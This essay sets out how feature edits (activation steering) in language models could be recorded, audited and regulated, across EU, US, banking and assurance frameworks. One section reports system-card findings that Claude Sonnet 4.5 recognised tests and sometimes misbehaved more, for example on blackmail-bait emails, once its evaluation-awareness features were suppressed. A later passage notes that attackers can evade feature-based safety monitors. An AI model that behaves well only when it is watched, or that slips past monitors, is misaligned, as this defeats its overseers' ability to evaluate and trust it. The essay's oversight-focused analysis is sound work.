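A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the law. Its signatories undertake to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. A developer could try to reduce that risk with a feature edit, by suppressing the features that represent being tested. The European Parliament and Council note that following such a code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission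 has assessed as adequate.

Customers who edit someone else's model may have no such duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a feature takes almost no computing power, even when it greatly changes the model's behaviour.

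In at least one case, a feature edit could itself be the safeguard the law requires. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Suppressing a "nudity" feature isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive. To be adequate, a safeguard must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around it. The company would need test results to show this, even if the feature's name were accurate.

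### Officials who can ask questions

Company files are more useful to a regulator who can question the people who wrote them. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, the AI Office usually supervises that system, though national authorities remain responsible for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office the power to order access to these systems and explanations of them. Its officials can inspect company offices, copy records, question staff and bring in independent auditors. A company that gives misleading answers can face a fine.

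This is close to accountability in Bovens's strict sense, and it includes the access to people that Maurice Chiodo wants auditors to have. If J. Smith worked on a chatbot that the AI Office supervises, the Office's officials could ask which other features Smith had tried. But they don't have to investigate any particular edit, and they can't inspect a vector that the company never kept. The Office can order a company to retain documents, but this helps only with documents that still exist.

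National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation through the supervising authority. They are entitled to receive it in accessible language and in a machine-readable format. For a feature edit, the label might satisfy the accessible-language requirement, and the stored vector might satisfy the machine-readable one.

### American laws and bank supervision

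American rules require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a short report with each new model or "substantially modified" version. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. In practice, these larger developers set their own threshold for reporting feature edits.

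SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include a label that made a dangerous edit sound safe. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause something like more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that miscalculates one patient's dose would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. Neither law requires a company to keep records of internal edits.

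Banks are used to stricter supervision of their models. For years, the main American guidance was SR 11-7. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, an article on a compliance news site, reports that three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version. The new guidance also sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers.

Other laws still apply to decisions that a language model influences. Under Regulation B, a bank that refuses credit must give the actual, specific principal reasons, even if its model is complicated. Regulatory Council recommends that auditors sample refusals and check whether the stated reasons match what drove the decisions. Feature edits make this check more important, because reasons that were accurate in March may be wrong after an engineer weakens a feature in April. Regulatory Council also warns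 that an approval given before a supplier's update is not evidence of current oversight.

Two Barclays researchers, Tatsat and Shater, want banks to look inside the models as well. *Beyond the black box* (2026) presents mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, as a way to identify and locate modifications in a model's mechanisms. This would be useful to banks because suppliers update their models, and comparing internal features before and after an update might reveal a change the supplier hadn't mentioned.

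Locating a change is not enough, because Regulation B concerns the reasons for individual refusals. The bank would also have many changes to sort through, since Chopra found that retraining can shift unrelated features. The proposal makes most sense if the bank uses the features to decide what to test. For example, if features about income had changed, the bank could run last month's applications through both versions of the model and compare the decisions.

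### A label as a criterion for assurance

Instead of relying on a regulator, the hospital could hire an assurance firm to check the refusal edit. Under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, the firm can accept the job only if suitable criteria are available. Criteria are the benchmarks used to measure something, as accounting rules are for a company's profits. The standard requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

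Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make a decision. The hospital wants its chatbot to turn away dangerous requests, so "refusal" is a relevant label. A label such as "words that often follow *good*" would be irrelevant even if it were accurate.

The refusal label does worst on completeness. Criteria are complete if they don't leave out anything that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. The label leaves out the chatbot's refusal of two thirds of safe requests, which few hospitals would ignore.

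Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who use them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Two firms whose only criterion was the word "refusal" might disagree about whether an answer that gives a warning and then helps anyway counts as one, and they would have no agreed procedure for deciding. Lan and colleagues point out that interpretability research has no widely enforced standards for auditing its experiments, unlike biology, where researchers have agreed on the minimum information to report for some kinds of experiment.

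Neutrality is a problem because the developer usually picks the label. "Gender bias awareness" sounds like something a model should have more of, but turning the feature up made Claude 3 Sonnet more biased. "Mentions of gender bias" would have been a more neutral name. Labels are usually understandable, which probably explains much of their appeal. The standard lets a firm weight the five qualities differently for different jobs, but the firm would struggle to defend a criterion that left out the main side effects, even if it was easy to understand.

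The firm could use other criteria. For example, the hospital and the maker might agree that, on a fixed set of requests, the edited model must refuse at least 90% of the harmful ones and at most 10% of the safe ones, and that it must lose no more than 2 points on the MMLU exam benchmark. With the feature fixed at 10, Phi-3 Mini would meet the first condition, refusing 90.7% of harmful requests, but fail the other two. Someone would have to justify the thresholds, but two firms that ran the tests would probably reach the same verdict. They could apply the same criteria to a system prompt or a retrained model without knowing any feature's name.

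### Edits described in system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly about the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, is almost 150 pages long. It is a useful example because Anthropic edited named features during the safety assessment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often seemed to detect when it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were also active when researchers showed the model emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

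According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic also took directions in the same experiments from pairs of contrasting sentences, which presented a scenario as either fictional or real. "Suppressing evaluation awareness" therefore covers edits with two different origins. The features came from a dictionary and were named afterwards, whereas the researchers wrote the sentence pairs to capture a distinction they had already chosen.

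One feature seems to be about dishonest or artificial material and the other about a community and its favourite subject. Neither name means "being tested", so the rise in misbehaviour has several possible explanations. The model may behave well partly because it detects that it is being watched, which would be worrying. The edit may also have made it worse at noticing suspicious content, and so easier to deceive with a trick email, whether or not it classifies the situation as a test. Turning down "AI safety" might have made the model give less weight to safety too. The edit could also have done general damage, as O'Brien and colleagues' edits did.

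Control edits can help separate these explanations. If suppressing unrelated features by the same amount causes just as much misbehaviour, general damage is the likely cause. Edits based on the contrasting sentences also help, because they should have different side effects. If both kinds of edit have the same result, the test-awareness explanation becomes more convincing.

To repeat the experiment, an outsider would need the layer, the strength, the exact directions, the test scenarios and the model's weights. Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so even a card that gave all the other details would not be enough. Readers of the card have only Anthropic's own account of what it did, without confirmation from an auditor.

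Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* again includes evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that this model is significantly more likely than earlier ones to mention being tested. Tests and real use also appear largely distinguishable in its internal representations. Anthropic has found only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considers the trend worth watching closely.

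Each of these findings needs different evidence. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test and train a probe to see whether its activations differ between tests and real use. The claim about modest effects is the hardest to support. If it rests on feature edits, the edits may not have removed the model's awareness of being tested, since directions that detect something well are often poor at changing it. An auditor would want evidence that the edits had worked before accepting the claim.

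### Edits in tests and edits in products

Anthropic made the Sonnet 4.5 edits during its pre-release assessment to learn about the unedited model. Side effects in such a test can invalidate the conclusion, but they don't reach customers. When a developer edits a feature in a deployed model, the edit is part of the product, so its side effects reach users.

Public examples of deployed edits are much harder to find. The best known is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic offered for about a day in May 2024 as a demonstration. Anthropic announced which feature it had amplified, and users could check the label by asking for a recipe and seeing whether the answer mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

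An edit to a commercial chatbot's refusal or good-faith feature would be harder to notice. A customer who got an unhelpful answer couldn't tell whether the cause was an edit, a new system prompt or chance. The developer of a general-purpose model could describe the edit in the documentation it keeps for the AI Office, and its customers might never hear of it.

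## What a record of an internal edit would need to contain

Documentation for the AI Office is of little use unless a reader can tell from it exactly what the developer did (premise 1). J. Smith's log entry doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't identify the dictionary that feature 22373 comes from. Even from a complete description of the change, the hospital couldn't tell what effect the change had.

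### Existing forms

A model card is a short public description of a model, with its intended uses and test results. It describes the model at release, so it can go out of date as soon as an engineer edits a feature. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) suggests adding a deployment manifest that would list a digital fingerprint for each part of the running system, including the weights, the system prompt, any edits to activations and the settings for choosing the next word. An auditor could then tell whether any part had changed since the evaluation, even if the contents stayed secret.

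Other fields come from ordinary software logs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises those listed in compliance guides: who or what acted, which human authorised it, the operation, the data involved, the result of any policy check, and a timestamp that nobody can alter unnoticed. The system should write the entry when the event happens, since people reconstructing it later may misremember.

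The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise in advance the changes that a manufacturer expects to make to a medical device after approval. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes, how it will test them and how they might affect patients. A pre-declared range for a chatbot's refusal feature would suit this format.

For interpretability research, Lan and colleagues want auditors to specify the checkpoint (the saved version of the weights), the tokenizer, the random seeds, the hardware, the code and the exact test set. They also want researchers to report each intervention in a structured format so that an auditor can recompute the statistics.

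These forms were not designed for feature edits, so a full record has to combine them and add fields that steering experiments show are necessary.

### Identifying the change

The record should give the model's checkpoint, tokenizer, numerical precision and serving software. A name is not enough, because "Llama 3 8B" covers both a base version and a chat version, and a company can replace the weights behind a product name at any time. Even without steering, Fan and colleagues' model became more likely to gamble when they ran it in a different set-up. Without these details, someone who fails to reproduce an effect can't tell whether the edit or the model is different.

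The record should also give the layer and the token positions of the edit. Templeton and colleagues edited every token, while Duan edited only the last token of each passage. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the first method changes 1,000 activations and the second changes one. The record should state whether the edit applies to tokens the model itself writes.

A reader can look up the feature using its number and the dictionary's name and revision. The stored vector lets them repeat the edit even if the dictionary disappears. If the edit sets a feature to a fixed value, they also need the encoder.

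The record would also need to state the operation, the sign and the strength. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes steering Gemma 2 9B at strengths from −180 to 300, a wider range than in its Llama experiment. According to the paper, the two scales aren't directly comparable because the autoencoders normalise activations differently. For example, if one dictionary's software divides activations by 20 before encoding them, a strength of 5 in its units equals 100 in the model's units.

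The safest solution is to store the vector after all the scaling, so that no units remain to be misread. This also helps when an edit combines many features, as in the Gemma experiment, which used 100. If every feature is simply added, then

x′ = x + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀₀d₁₀₀ = x + v

and a second engineer needs only v to repeat the edit. An auditor also needs the list of features, to see how the company arrived at v.

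Some edits vary between requests. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* proposes different strengths for different customers, and edits that switch on only in certain situations. One example is a service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that a customer is angry. For such edits, the company has to record the rule and log the value used for each request. Without these records, an auditor who tested only polite messages would never see the edit take effect.

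### When a supplier withdraws its labels

Goodfire published that post in November 2024 to persuade engineers to build products with its features. According to a notice at the top, dated February 2026, the company has deprecated its demonstration interface and its API, through which customers' software connected to the service. "Deprecated" usually means that the supplier no longer supports a product and may remove it.

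Suppose a travel company had logged an edit as "Goodfire feature *concise answers*, +0.4" and relied on the service for everything else. An auditor in 2027 would have only that phrase and number, and might be unable to find out which passages the label was based on, who or what wrote it, or what 0.4 meant in Goodfire's units. A copy of the dictionary might survive elsewhere, but the auditor would need a way to confirm it was the same one.

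The company should therefore archive the label, the passages behind it, the units and both halves of the autoencoder on the day it makes the edit. These records are small enough to store easily. The dictionary that Chojnacki used for Llama-3-8B has 65,536 features with 4,096 numbers each, so its encoder and decoder together take up about 2 gigabytes at standard precision, and a single vector takes up 16 kilobytes.

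### Recording the reason

Each label needs an author (often a language model), a date, the text it was based on, its test scores and a status. *Understanding AI from the Inside* asks regulators to separate automated hypotheses, which it treats as weak evidence, from validated findings that have passed human or causal checks. Neuronpedia's label for the good-faith feature would enter the record as a hypothesis. Tests on new text could validate it as a description of what activates the feature, but the feature's effect would need a separate label and status, because what activates a feature often differs from what the feature does.

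The same review proposes that human experts check a random sample of automated explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged. For an edit with only a few features, experts could check every label, mixed with others so that the experts don't know which ones the company hopes to use.

The engineer should write down the purpose of the edit before running the tests, and should describe it as behaviour specific enough to test. "Refuse at least 90% of harmful requests and at most 10% of safe ones" is specific enough, but "improve safety" is too vague. If the purpose isn't fixed in advance, an engineer could try 40 features and then describe whatever the best one did as the goal, so the record should also list every feature tried.

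Someone other than the engineer who makes the edit should approve it. This rule, called separation of duties, is a standard control in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures.

### Measuring the effect

The record should give the unsteered baseline, the result with the edit and the uncertainty of the difference. If p₀ is the refusal rate without the edit, p₁ the rate with it, and n the number of requests in each of two separate samples, an approximate 95% interval is

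(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

If refusals rise from 58% to 91% after an edit and each sample has 200 requests, the increase is 33 points, give or take 8. With 20 requests per sample, the margin is 25 points, so the edit's effect may be much smaller than 33 points. Sending the same requests to the edited and unedited versions usually narrows the margin, though the calculation is slightly different.

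*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives companies a good reason not to replace these tests with a reading of the model's internals. It covers 12 tasks in six models, steered with "function vectors", which are directions that make a model perform a task. The researchers also used the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words. Steering could succeed even when the lens didn't find the correct answer at any layer, while the lens found the answer but steering failed in only 3 of 72 cases. These vectors didn't come from sparse autoencoders, but Neuronpedia's lists of promoted words rely on a similar readout.

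Side-effect tests should cover abilities that the label doesn't mention, and they need a control. An engineer can generate 19 random directions, scale them to the same length as the real edit and apply them at the same layer and positions. If maths scores fall just as much with random directions, switching to a different feature may not prevent the loss. If refusals also rise just as much, the feature's label explains very little of that rise. If the feature were no different from a random direction, the real edit would have a 1 in 20 chance of raising refusals more than all 19 random ones.

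Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, because a model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. One emotion-steering experiment in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares learned features with fixed and random controls under a shared "KL budget". KL divergence measures how far an edit shifts the next-token probabilities:

KL = Σ p(w) · log[p(w)/q(w)]

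Here p(w) is the probability of word w with the edit and q(w) is its probability without it. Holding the overall disruption equal across directions shows whether the feature achieves more of the intended effect than the others do. Running both controls would be best, since a feature might pass one and fail the other.

### Limits, withdrawal and retesting

The range of validity lists the conditions the company tested, such as edit strengths, languages, topics and conversation lengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a vector that reduces toxic language on a prepared test may fail on new slang or in other languages. Without this list, readers may assume that a result from short English questions applies to long conversations in Spanish.

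The review also points out that a steering vector that stops working raises no error. The record therefore needs to state which test results would lead to withdrawing the edit, how often the test is run, and who withdraws the edit. For example, if refusals of safe requests exceed 10% in a weekly test, the engineer on duty switches the edit off. Switching it off also changes the product, so the company has to decide in advance what will replace the edit and test that too.

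An edited model should be completely retested after a model update. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built edits into the weights of five models and then trained the models further on ordinary data. One edit made answers shorter. In SOLAR-10.7B, it cut the average answer from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, but further training raised the average to 128.2. In three Llama models, the same training left the shortened answers at the same length or made them even shorter.

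Across all of Glass and colleagues' runs, further training reversed at most 0.79% of the change to the weights. An inspector who checked SOLAR's weights would have found the edit almost intact and might have reported that it was still working. A second training method, on different data, left both of the edits they studied almost fully effective, so the loss of effect isn't inevitable. But a company can't tell whether an edit still works without testing the model's behaviour, which they recommend doing after any further training.

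### The record for the negotiation edit

Chojnacki's paper supplies many of these fields for the good-faith edit in Llama-3-8B. In the last column, "synthesis" marks what this reference adds to the existing forms.

| Field | What the paper gives | Status | Basis for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, with no exact revision or precision | Partly supplied | Lan and colleagues |
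| Layer | 25, but only in a link to Neuronpedia | Supplied indirectly | Synthesis |
| Token positions | No statement | Omitted | Synthesis |
| Dictionary and feature | Han's dictionary, revision 53425c3, feature 30695 | Supplied | Synthesis |
| Vector | Available from the dictionary | Supplied indirectly | Synthesis; Camargo asks for a fingerprint |
| Operation | Adds a multiple of the feature's direction | Supplied | Lan and colleagues |
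| Sign that lowers defection | Positive in the main text, negative in the appendix | Contradicted | Lan and colleagues |
| Strength | "Found experimentally", with no value for the main result | Omitted | Lan and colleagues |
| Label | Three different wordings | Contradicted | Synthesis |
| Evidence for the label | Top passages and a histogram, with no scores | Partly supplied | Synthesis; the status comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside* |
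| Purpose | A more cooperative agent | Supplied | Synthesis |
| Approver | None, as this was research | Not applicable | *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* |
| Unsteered baseline | 70% defection | Supplied | Lan and colleagues |
| Effect of adding the feature | 47% defection in the main text, 75% in the appendix | Contradicted | Lan and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | None | Omitted | Lan and colleagues |
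| Side effects | A check that the model still answers "green" or "blue" | Mostly omitted | Synthesis |
| Random-direction controls | None | Omitted | Synthesis |
| Range of validity | One game, one wording, 64 histories | Supplied indirectly | FDA plans; *Understanding AI from the Inside* |
| Conditions for withdrawal | None | Omitted | Synthesis |
| Retest after an update | None | Omitted | *Understanding AI from the Inside*; Glass and colleagues |

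A research paper doesn't need to name an approver or include a withdrawal plan. Chojnacki published the code, which may specify the strength and the token positions. But a company that wanted to use this edit would have to establish the sign, the strength and the positions before it could say what the edit was.

The usual formula can't supply the missing uncertainty, because the 64 histories are all the possible ones and there is no sampling error. The result could still depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the choice of green for cooperation. A better record would repeat the test with perhaps ten rewordings, half of them with the colours swapped, and give the range of results.

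The closest thing to a control is Chojnacki's histogram of the effects of many other features. For Llama, its centre is slightly below zero, so adding a feature tended to produce slightly less defection than subtracting it. A small part of the good-faith effect might come from adding any feature at all. But those features weren't random directions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Protecting the log

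A company could fill in every field and then change the recorded strength of the edit after an accident. A hash, which is a short code that a program computes from a file, makes this detectable because changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code. If the company gives the hash to a regulator on the day of the edit, an auditor can later compute it again and see whether the file is the same. A short entry needs some random text added before it is hashed, because an outsider could otherwise guess that the label was "refusal", compute the hash of that word and check whether it matches.

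An append-only log extends this to a whole series of edits. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the program that computes the fingerprint. Changing entry 5 changes h₅ and every fingerprint after it. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that builds such logs for reviewers, who need to trace one conclusion back to its evidence. Nakrani says most existing monitoring tools serve the engineers who run the system.

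If someone deletes the last three entries from a chained log, the remaining chain is still valid. The documentation for *PerceptFence* (2026), a system that uses such a chain, describes this weakness. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a remedy in which other systems keep their own copies of the fingerprints they have encountered and regularly check that the main log still contains them. A regulator who received the latest fingerprint every night could do the same.

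Logs can also lose entries by accident. In the tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, 9.66% of records vanished without warning when two programs wrote to the log at once, and 31.32% vanished when eight did. A chatbot that runs on hundreds of machines could easily lose records of edits this way, so the company should number its log entries and look for gaps. An auditor who finds a gap should ask about it before suspecting fraud.

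### Proving that the logged edit is running

A perfect log is no help if the chatbot runs a different edit. Customers can't settle this by looking at answers, as Camargo shows with a short proof. Let P(w) be the probability that a model gives to word w, and Q(w) the probability that customers observe. A company can get from P to Q while the model is running by adding

log[Q(w)/P(w)]

to the model's score for each word. It could also train a new model that produces Q directly. Suppose a travel assistant recommends hotel A 20% of the time and hotel B 80% of the time, and the company wants an even split. The adjustment multiplies the first probability by 2.5 and the second by 0.625, which makes both 50%. A retrained model with the same 50% figures would look identical from outside.

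This proof concerns adjustments to the final scores, but Camargo argues that hidden prompts and activation edits cause the same difficulty. Camargo doesn't claim that any major company secretly steers its products.

An auditor needs some help from the company to find out what is running. Camargo suggests secure hardware that signs a statement containing the time and the fingerprints of the weights, the edits, the sampling settings and the code. The signature's value depends on who controls it, because a dishonest signer's signature proves only that the signer made the statement. *AEX* (2026), a design for signed statements about AI services that doesn't rely on secure hardware, lists what its signatures can't prove, including the exact weights and the absence of hidden prompts.

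Replaying an answer gives more direct evidence. *DiFR* (2025) describes rerunning a request on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, which leaves the provider very little freedom to produce different text. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. An auditor could run the trusted copy with the logged vector and look for differences. This should expose an edit that was missing or much stronger than the log states. However, the published result concerns compression, and a very weak edit might go undetected.

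*From Models to Services* (2026) reviews other checks. One of them, TOPLOC, records compact fingerprints of the model's activations so that a verifier can detect a change in the model, prompt or precision. It should also detect a feature edit, which alters activations directly. The only reviewed check that customers can run alone statistically compares the service's answers with those from a reference copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of distortions. Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, so they can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. They might notice that something changed on 4 May but not learn that it was the refusal feature.

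### Records of prompts and retraining

A company that wants a more cooperative negotiating agent could instead write "negotiate in good faith" in the system prompt, or retrain the model on examples of fair bargaining. Each choice leaves a different record:

| | Prompt | Retraining | Feature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change | The full text | New weights | A vector with its layer, positions and strength |
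| What a reader can understand | The instruction | The training examples | The label, if it is accurate |
| What the record hides | Whether the model obeys | What the model learned from the examples | What else the vector changes |
| Trace in the running system | Text that may leak | Different weights | Usually none in the prompt or the weights |

I think the prompt's record is the easiest to interpret, because the log contains the words the model receives. A feature's label is a description that somebody added, and the model never uses it. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that models can follow instructions less well in long conversations, so a prompt that works in the first exchange may have little influence by the fiftieth. It also cites evidence that later training on unrelated tasks can undo safety training.

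Goodfire, like Fan and colleagues, sees finer control as an advantage of feature edits, but finer control also means more settings to test. A company that uses a different steering strength for each of ten customer groups has ten edits to validate, even though they all have the same label in the log. Goodfire also concedes in its post that steering can't teach a model new facts, so some changes will need retraining even if an auditor would prefer a feature edit.

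The boundary between an edit and retraining isn't always clear. Glass and colleagues explain that an edit which removes a direction d can become a permanent part of the weights. If W is a matrix of weights that writes to the residual stream, the edited version is

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

where d has length 1 and dᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row. A constant addition, as in Chojnacki's experiment, can't go into these matrices in the same way.

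Every column of W′ − W is a multiple of d, so anyone with the weights from before and after the edit can recover the direction, even if the company never logged it. Ordinary retraining rarely leaves such a simple pattern. An auditor would still have to work out what the direction does, and the pattern would be harder to see if the company retrained the model after the edit.

The same behavioural tests suit all three methods, so a company could use one form for all its changes, with a different first page for each method.

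### Cost, trade secrets and box-ticking

Developers may object that this takes too much time and computing power, and the strongest proofs are slow. According to *From Models to Services*, zkLLM can prove that a model ran correctly without revealing its weights, but a single proof takes up to 15 minutes, and the reported models have at most 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking a random sample of the calculation, but its proofs are somewhat larger and give a statistical guarantee rather than a full one.

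Random audits also reduce the burden. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to the details of each answer as it produces them, which takes about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. An auditor poses as a customer, then reveals their identity right after receiving an answer and asks for proof. The provider doesn't have to prove every answer, but it can't predict which ones the auditor will choose.

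For most companies, designing good side-effect tests will probably take more work than storing vectors or proofs. The effort should depend on the use. A chatbot that answers patients' questions needs 19 random controls, which would be unnecessary for a one-day demonstration about a bridge.

Trade secrecy is a more serious objection, but a company can meet much of it by publishing a fingerprint of the file, which doesn't reveal the file itself. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, is meant to hide even the number of layers and the number format while letting anyone verify a proof on an ordinary computer. There is also a safety reason for some secrecy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that attackers who know which features a safety monitor uses may write inputs that avoid activating them.

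A company could give the regulator's auditors the complete record, customers the test results and limits, and the public only the fingerprint. Withholding test results from customers as a trade secret protects a company's sales more than its technology.

The hardest objection to answer is that filling in the record could become box-ticking. A company could complete all 20 fields but choose side-effect tests it knows the model will pass. Lan and colleagues, who share this worry, recommend keeping standards minimal. Letting the auditor choose some of the tests after the company has filed its record would also help. If J. Smith's employer had tested only history questions, an auditor could add the maths problems.

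Lan and colleagues also answer the complaint that the field is too young for standards. They say that general methods such as steering are likely to last, and that early drafts can change as people find faults. This seems right for most of the record, though the fields for dictionaries and feature numbers may soon be outdated. If engineers stop using sparse autoencoders, they could delete those fields and keep the vector, the baseline and the tests.
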